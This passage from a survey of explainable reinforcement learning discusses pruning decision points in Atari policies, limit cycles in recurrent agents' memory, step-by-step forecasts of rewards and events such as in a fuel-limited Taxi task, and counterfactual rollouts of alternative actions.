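To find out what separated the branches, Danesh and colleagues compared pairs of frames that led to different ones. Their maps use the same kind of attribution as the CoinRun study, but with one frame as the starting point for the other, so the scores add up to the difference between the two frames' observation codes. In Pong, the maps highlighted the ball and the tips of the paddles. The ball starts in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the policy had learned a separate loop for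 each. A viewer could easily mistake the highlighting for a sign of tactics.

The researchers then tested whether the branches mattered by removing one at a time, starting with the least used, and made the machine take the most common branch instead. If the score held up, they left the branch out.

| Task | Decision points | After pruning | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
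| Ms. Pacman | 34 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,080 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Cart-pole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

Removing every decision point from the seven Atari policies lowered none of their scores and left each policy as a fixed list of actions that did not depend on the screen. The same was true of policies trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm. Lunar Lander was different because its starting conditions vary and the policy needs its observations to land.

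Danesh and colleagues compare such a policy to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The comparison also shows the limits of pruning as an explanation. The temperature correctly explains why the driver took that road, even though it made no difference to the journey. Similarly, the position of the ball did select the loop in Pong, and pruning shows only that the selection had no effect on the score.

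These Atari games were deterministic, so a fixed list of actions that works once will always work, and time and the screen carry almost the same information. This may be why one analysis found a Pong policy that needed no memory and the other found one that needed no observations. When Danesh and colleagues tried versions of the games with randomness, different episodes produced mostly different codes, and the machines became too large to analyse. The method has therefore worked best on small control tasks and on games that the agent could have played without seeing the screen.

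### Loops in memory

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hidden state as continuous numbers and studies its path over time. It treats the policy's memory and the environment as one system with a joint state xₜ = (sₜ, hₜ), where sₜ is the environment's state and hₜ is the policy's hidden state. Each step of the closed loop turns xₜ into xₜ₊₁.

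Their agents attempt the same task many times in a row. In the maze task, an agent sees only the 3 × 3 squares around it on a 10 × 10 grid. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its memory, so it can use what it learned about the maze. The researchers also used Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels that includes CoinRun. They trained three types of network (simple recurrent networks, gated recurrent units and the newer Mamba) with PPO, which uses gradients, and with an evolution strategy, which tries random changes to the weights.

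Once an agent had settled on a route, its hidden state traced nearly the same closed loop in every episode. Li and colleagues identify these loops as limit cycles, which are repeating paths that attract nearby paths. A pendulum clock has a limit cycle because its mechanism restores the usual swing after a push. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its swing, but it has no limit cycle because a push leaves it swinging higher forever.

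To tell the two cases apart, the researchers ran each system twice, with a tiny disturbance in the second run, and measured the distance δ between the runs. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is the average logarithm of the factor by which this distance changes per step. Over a large number of steps K, it comes to about

λ = (1/K) ln(δₜ₊ₖ / δₜ), with k = K.

A disturbance dies out if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. For the lamp policy, the gap between two copies of the memory that receive the same observations shrinks by 10% at every step, so λ = ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11.

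Li and colleagues computed the indicator over 1,000 steps and found it consistently negative for trained networks and positive for networks with random weights. They show this for gated networks in mazes, gated networks in the Procgen game Jumper, and Mamba in Jumper. In a separate test, they added noise to the hidden state, which soon returned to its loop in mazes and most of the games shown. Recovery took much longer in Bossfight and Bigfish, where the agent has to react to moving enemies or fish and rarely sees the same sequence twice.

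A network can have a negative indicator without being trained. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) prove that one standard type of recurrent unit always forgets its starting state when the inputs are the same, even with random weights. They also trained agents whose recurrent part stayed random, and these generally performed about as well as fully trained ones. The positive values for Li and colleagues' random networks may therefore depend on the type of network and how its initial weights were set.

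A negative indicator doesn't show that an agent behaves well, either, because an agent that always ends up stuck in the same corner is also stable. In *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Reinforcement Learning Safety and Robustness Verification*, Nasir and Zenati (2025) use a related measure for policies without memory and look for attractors away from the goal, where an agent can become trapped.

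### The rhythm of repeated episodes

Li and colleagues discuss the possibility that repeated inputs cause the loops, since an agent that repeats the same route in the same maze receives the same observations in the same order. They prove that if the inputs repeat and each update brings nearby hidden states closer together, the hidden state must settle into a loop with the same period.

Even the lamp policy would settle into a loop. Suppose the agent walks the corridor repeatedly, always with a green lamp, and keeps its memory between episodes. Just after the lamp, h is 1 in the first episode, 1.43 in the second and 1.62 in the third, and it approaches 1.76. After that, h repeats the same loop every eight steps, although the policy has no strategy beyond "green means left".

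Li and colleagues argue that repetition is only part of the explanation. They started a network from 100,000 random hidden states and repeatedly fed it the observations recorded on one route. Many of these states settled into loops, but most of the loops were "ghost orbits", whose actions did not match the route that had produced the observations. An agent on a ghost orbit would leave the route and so stop receiving those observations. Only a few groups of loops produced matching actions, and the researchers found none of these in random networks.

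The check rules out the idea that any loop under a repeating input will sustain itself. But every agent that reliably repeats a route must take actions that match it. Once the agent repeats the route and the effects of small disturbances on its memory fade, a loop follows. Training has to supply the successful route, and the loop adds little evidence about how the agent chooses it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that policies for tasks without repeated episodes may settle into other patterns or none at all.

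### Which route the memory holds

The more informative result relates loops to behaviour. Li and colleagues turned each route into an image that is brightest along the path, and represented each loop by its centre in the space of hidden states. They describe the result as a match in geometry, but the centre gives only a loop's location, not its shape.

Similar routes had loops in similar places. The correlation between the distances among routes and the distances among their loops was 0.95 for one set of maze agents, and 0.85 and 0.75 for two sets of Jumper agents. Canonical correlation analysis, which looks for weighted sums of the hidden units that track weighted sums of the image pixels, found ten independent pairs with correlations above 0.7.

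As a control, they generated random hidden states that would produce the same actions, and found only about three strong pairs. But they drew a new state for each step, so these sequences contained no memory of earlier observations. An untrained network given the real observations would be a stricter comparison. Wang and colleagues found that untrained networks can retain information for hundreds of steps, so similar routes might well give similar hidden states without training.

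Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by intervening on an agent's memory. A maze agent that starts with an empty memory usually needs about 250 steps to settle on its best route. When they gave it the hidden state from a loop it had already settled into, it needed about 50. It still needed about 50 when they kept only the directions in the hidden state that correlated most strongly with the route and randomised the rest, but about 250 when they randomised those directions instead. The hidden state therefore contains the route in a form that the policy uses.

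This can partly explain a single action. An agent may have turned left at a junction that looks like several others because its memory held a route that goes left there. A saliency map of the 3 × 3 view could not show this. But the explanation only describes a regime, much as the gait phases did for the stride of a policy without memory. It doesn't identify the earlier observation that put the route in memory, or explain why the agent prefers that route to another.

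The agent settles those matters in its first few hundred steps, while it is still exploring and before there is a loop to analyse. Li and colleagues leave that period to future work. Explaining a wrong turn made then would require changing an earlier observation, as with the lamp.

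## Explaining an action by what is expected to follow

The corridor example explains a turn by the lamp the agent saw earlier. Someone who asks "why left?" may instead want to know what the agent expects to gain by going left. An agent that learns Q-values already estimates this, but it gives each estimate as a single number.

### Two actions worth 0.81

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 0.81 immediately and nothing afterwards. The second gives a reward of 1 two steps later, which is also worth 0.9² × 1 = 0.81 at the moment of choice.

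| Action | Reward now | One step later | Two steps later | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |

The two actions have equal Q-values, but the difference between them could matter a great deal. For example, if an operator plans to stop the agent after the next step, the second action is worth nothing.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) proves that, in tasks with several equally good courses of action, the Q-value is not enough to work out afterwards what the agent expected to follow its action. The paper concludes that the agent has to store this information during training. Its method keeps a "belief map" for each state and action, which records how often the agent expects to visit every later state and action, giving less weight to later visits. The map learns from the same experience as the Q-values.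 In small tasks where both start at zero, multiplying each entry in the map by the reward for that visit and adding up the results gives exactly the Q-value. The map adds up visits over time, so it doesn't show when the agent expects each visit to happen.

### A prediction for each future step

Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, make a separate prediction for each future step. They start with an outcome function o, which assigns a number to every transition from one state to the next. The number could be the reward, or it could be 1 if a certain event happens and 0 otherwise. Putting o in place of the reward in the definition of a Q-value gives a general value function:

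Q_o(s, a) = E[o₀ + γo₁ + γ²o₂ + …]

The expected future outcome O_h(s, a) is the expected value of o after h steps, if the agent starts with action a in state s and then follows its policy. For an event, this is the probability that the event happens at that step. The general value function is the discounted sum of these predictions:

Q_o(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

An explanation has to stop at some horizon H. If each outcome lies between −1 and 1, the discounted outcomes it leaves out total at most γᴴ / (1 − γ) in magnitude. With γ = 0.99 and H = 30, that is about 74 out of a maximum value of 100, so the bound is weak unless most episodes end within the horizon.

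To learn the predictions, the method first estimates F_h(s, a), the discounted total of the first h outcomes. F₀ is always 0. Each time the agent moves from s to s′ with outcome o, an update shifts F_h(s, a) towards

o + γF_{h−1}(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action that the policy would take in s′. The ten-step total from one state therefore learns from the nine-step total at the next. Subtracting neighbouring totals then gives the individual predictions:

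O_h = (F_{h+1} − F_h) / γʰ

For the second action in the example, F₁ and F₂ are 0 and F₃ is 0.81, so O₂ = 0.81 / 0.9² = 1.

The method needs only recorded single steps, not simulations of whole futures. These steps can come from an agent that explores at random, because the policy is used only to choose a′. The method can therefore make predictions for actions that the policy would never take. Ruggeri and colleagues prove that the totals converge to the correct values in small tasks, as long as the exploring agent keeps trying every action in every state.

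### A taxi short of fuel

The researchers tested the method on a version of Taxi with fuel and traffic added. Taxi is a small grid world in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. In this version, every move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of leaving the taxi stuck where it is. The reward is 10 for the pickup, 20 for the drop-off, -1 for each move and -100 for running out of fuel. The researchers trained a near-optimal policy, then trained predictors for six events over 30 steps.

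One example compared two states that differed only in fuel level. With 10 units, the predictors gave a high probability of a pickup at steps 4 to 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 to 10. With 9 units, they forecast refuelling between steps 4 and 12, a pickup from step 18 and a drop-off from about step 23. The forecasts show that one unit less fuel sends the taxi on a long detour, whereas an attribution over the current inputs could at best mark the fuel level as important.

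They don't show why the threshold lies there, but the risk of running out of fuel may explain it. Judging by the timings, the direct trip takes eight moves. If the taxi never turned back, it would run out of fuel on about 7% of such trips with 10 units and on about 23% with 9.

In another state, Ruggeri and colleagues compared the policy's choice, south, with going east. After a move south, the taxi would probably pick up the passenger at step 2 and finish at step 7, but it had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. After a move east, it would refuel first. The forecasts showed a comparable risk on both routes, although a viewer might assume that the detour was safer. South was the better choice mainly because the eastern route needed more moves and a stop for fuel.

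The task is small enough to calculate the true probabilities exactly. The mean squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02. This average makes the estimates look more accurate than they are, because most events have a probability near 0 at most steps. The largest error, averaged over ten runs, was 0.28 for actions the policy chose and 0.78 for the others. Ruggeri and colleagues call the explanations reliable and trustworthy, but any comparison with a rejected action depends on the less reliable estimates for actions the policy did not choose.

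### Splitting the network's own estimate

The taxi's predictors are separate from its policy. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, a thesis at the University of Southampton, instead changes the network that chooses the actions. The method, temporal reward decomposition, first appeared in a paper by Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. It rests on the fact that the expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations:

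Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁] + γE[Rₜ₊₂] + γ²E[Rₜ₊₃] + …

In the thesis's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. Split by time step, these are (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for up and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for down. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so down has the higher Q-value only because its points come sooner.

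A standard DQN outputs one number per action. Towers's version outputs N + 1 numbers: the discounted reward expected at each of the next N steps and the total expected after that. The agent adds them up to get the Q-value and chooses its action as usual. Training only the sum did not produce the right split, as one would expect, since every split with the same total has the same error. Each output therefore has its own target, calculated from the outputs for the best action in the next state:

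- The target for the first output is the reward that the agent has just received.
- The target for each later output is γ times the next state's output for one step earlier.
- The target for the final total is γ times the sum of the next state's last two outputs.

An algorithm can learn step-by-step predictions directly from another policy's data, because Towers's targets use the same recorded single steps as ordinary Q-learning. Ruggeri and colleagues write that this is impossible, which is why they learn totals first.

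Towers used trained DQN agents for Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman to train new networks. The new networks learned first from the old agents' recorded play and then from their own, with a penalty for departing from the old agents' choices. They approached the old agents' scores within 4 million frames, a tenth of the original training. If a new network replaces the old one, its forecasts come from the same policy that chooses the actions. A new network used only to explain the old one is a surrogate, and it may predict rewards at different times than the original does.

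A 40-step forecast for one Breakout frame showed a reward about every 15 steps. In Space Invaders, the forecast spread distant rewards over several steps because the agent couldn't predict exactly when later hits would occur. For a Seaquest frame, Towers subtracted the forecast for doing nothing from the forecast for firing. The difference was positive at first, then negative, then close to zero, so waiting would only have delayed the reward.

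A forecast of rewards doesn't show where they come from. In Ms. Pacman, a reward of 1 looks the same whether the agent eats a dot or a ghost. This may be one reason why such forecasts rarely helped people identify an agent's goal in the study by Towers and colleagues. Separate probabilities for each event, as in the taxi task, would distinguish the two.

### Playing out the alternative

With a simulator, researchers can try an alternative action and watch what happens. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) compares the consequences of the agent's choice with those of the choice a user expected. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) force the agent to take its second-best action, return control to the policy for several steps and show the result next to what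 really happened.

In the first study, 115 people judged which rewards driving agents prioritized. Those who saw these comparisons were right 42% of the time, those who saw reward bars 45%, and those who saw both 64%. A second study with 49 people gave similar results, although 26 ranked the combination last of the three.

A single forced action often makes little difference. When Amitai and colleagues selected moments by the gap in Q-values, as some clip summaries do, the agents returned to their original path so quickly that the videos with and without the forced action were almost identical.

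Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, let the alternative last longer and let users describe it in ordinary language. Their system uses a language model in five roles. A coordinator selects the type of explanation, a coder writes any program it needs, an evaluator checks the program, a debugger helps to correct it, and an explainer puts the results into words. They tested it on a policy that controls two pumps feeding four connected tanks and has to keep the lower two at target levels. A user can ask for three kinds of alternative:

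- A different action, such as holding pump 1 at 2.5 volts for a certain time.
- A different style of behaviour, such as "more conservative".
- A different policy, such as a controller that only switches the pumps between two settings.

For the second kind, the system adjusts the policy's pump settings aₜ to new settings bₜ:

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + α(aₜ − bₜ₋₁)

An α below 1 makes the changes more gradual. With α = 0.3, if the policy jumps from 2 volts to 4 and stays there, the first two new settings are 2.6 and 3.02 volts. If the aₜ come from the original run, as the notation suggests, they respond to the original water levels, so the result doesn't show how a cautious controller would react once the levels had changed.

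These comparisons can explain behaviour that looks like a mistake. In one example, the policy sometimes responded to a change of target by first moving a water level in the wrong direction. The researchers simulated the opposite behaviour. The level in the first lower tank no longer moved the wrong way, but the same problem became worse in the second, and overall control deteriorated. The apparent mistake was part of a compromise, because the pumps affect several tanks at once.

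Kim and colleagues also tested whether the system understood requests. On 90 sample questions, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time when the prompt included examples and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried scored 88.7% and 85.0%. Requests for a different policy could also fail if the coder didn't write a working program. In seven rounds of ten such requests, the debugger significantly reduced the number of attempts and failures. These tests show that the system usually runs the comparison the user asked for. They don't measure whether the answers help anyone, and the researchers assessed the explanations only through examples.

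### Averages, luck and mistaken expectations

Splitting a Q-value by time still gives only average rewards, so it can hide risk. Suppose a third action brings an immediate reward of 1 with probability 0.81 and otherwise nothing. Its expected rewards are 0.81, 0 and 0, the same as those of the first action, whose reward is certain.

Event probabilities distinguish these two cases, but they don't show which events occur together. After the move south, the taxi had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel and a similar chance of completing the trip. A reader knows that only one of these can happen. If the events were less familiar, the reader couldn't tell from the same two numbers whether they exclude each other or always happen together. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that future work should predict the full distribution of outcomes.

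A single simulated future involves no averaging, so its outcome depends partly on luck. If the taxi gets stuck in the simulated trip south but not in the trip east, the difference in outcome is partly due to traffic. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that comparing two plausible simulations can mislead if hidden background factors differ between them. Replaying the same random events, as ACTER does for crashes, avoids this problem. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) do something similar without a simulator, by training models to predict how a different action would have changed a recorded trajectory under the same randomness. They use the models to train agents, not to explain them, but both uses require separating an action's effect from luck.

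Simulators and learned predictors can also be wrong, and Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may not be available in real applications. Ruggeri and colleagues warn that small errors in a learned model of the environment accumulate over a long simulation. Learned forecasts still explain only a single timestep, and they can go out of date. If traffic became heavier, the taxi's predictors would keep forecasting journeys in lighter traffic until someone retrained them.

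An agent may also have learned to expect something different from what will happen after an action. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded experience. The agent stopped drawing too early because, as its belief map showed, it overestimated the risk of going over 21 with another card. An accurate simulation would not have explained this caution, because it came from a false expectation. Forecasts from the network's own Q-values can reveal such errors, but only if the policy uses those values to choose its actions. The CoinRun agent's policy did not use its critic's values this way, and the agent ran through the wall that its critic rated highly.

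### Why saliency maps are still needed

Even an accurate forecast doesn't show which inputs the network used. Two Pong agents could predict winning a point at the same moment, one from the ball and the other from the opponent's paddle. Their forecasts would be identical until someone hid the paddle. A saliency map might reveal the difference in inputs, but it wouldn't show whether either agent predicted the point in 5 steps or in 50.

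*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) argues that showing users a simulation of what would have followed from the action they wanted doesn't explain why the agent rejected it. The researchers therefore trained a second model on recordings in reverse order, so that it could generate an earlier state in which the agent would have preferred that action.

Towers made a separate gradient-based saliency map for each predicted reward. In a Breakout frame, the map for the next step's reward concentrated on the ball, while the map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the bricks. A single map of the whole Q-value would have merged these patterns. Each map explains the forecast for only one action, so to explain why the paddle moved left rather than right, a researcher could map the difference between the two actions' forecasts at the step where they diverge.
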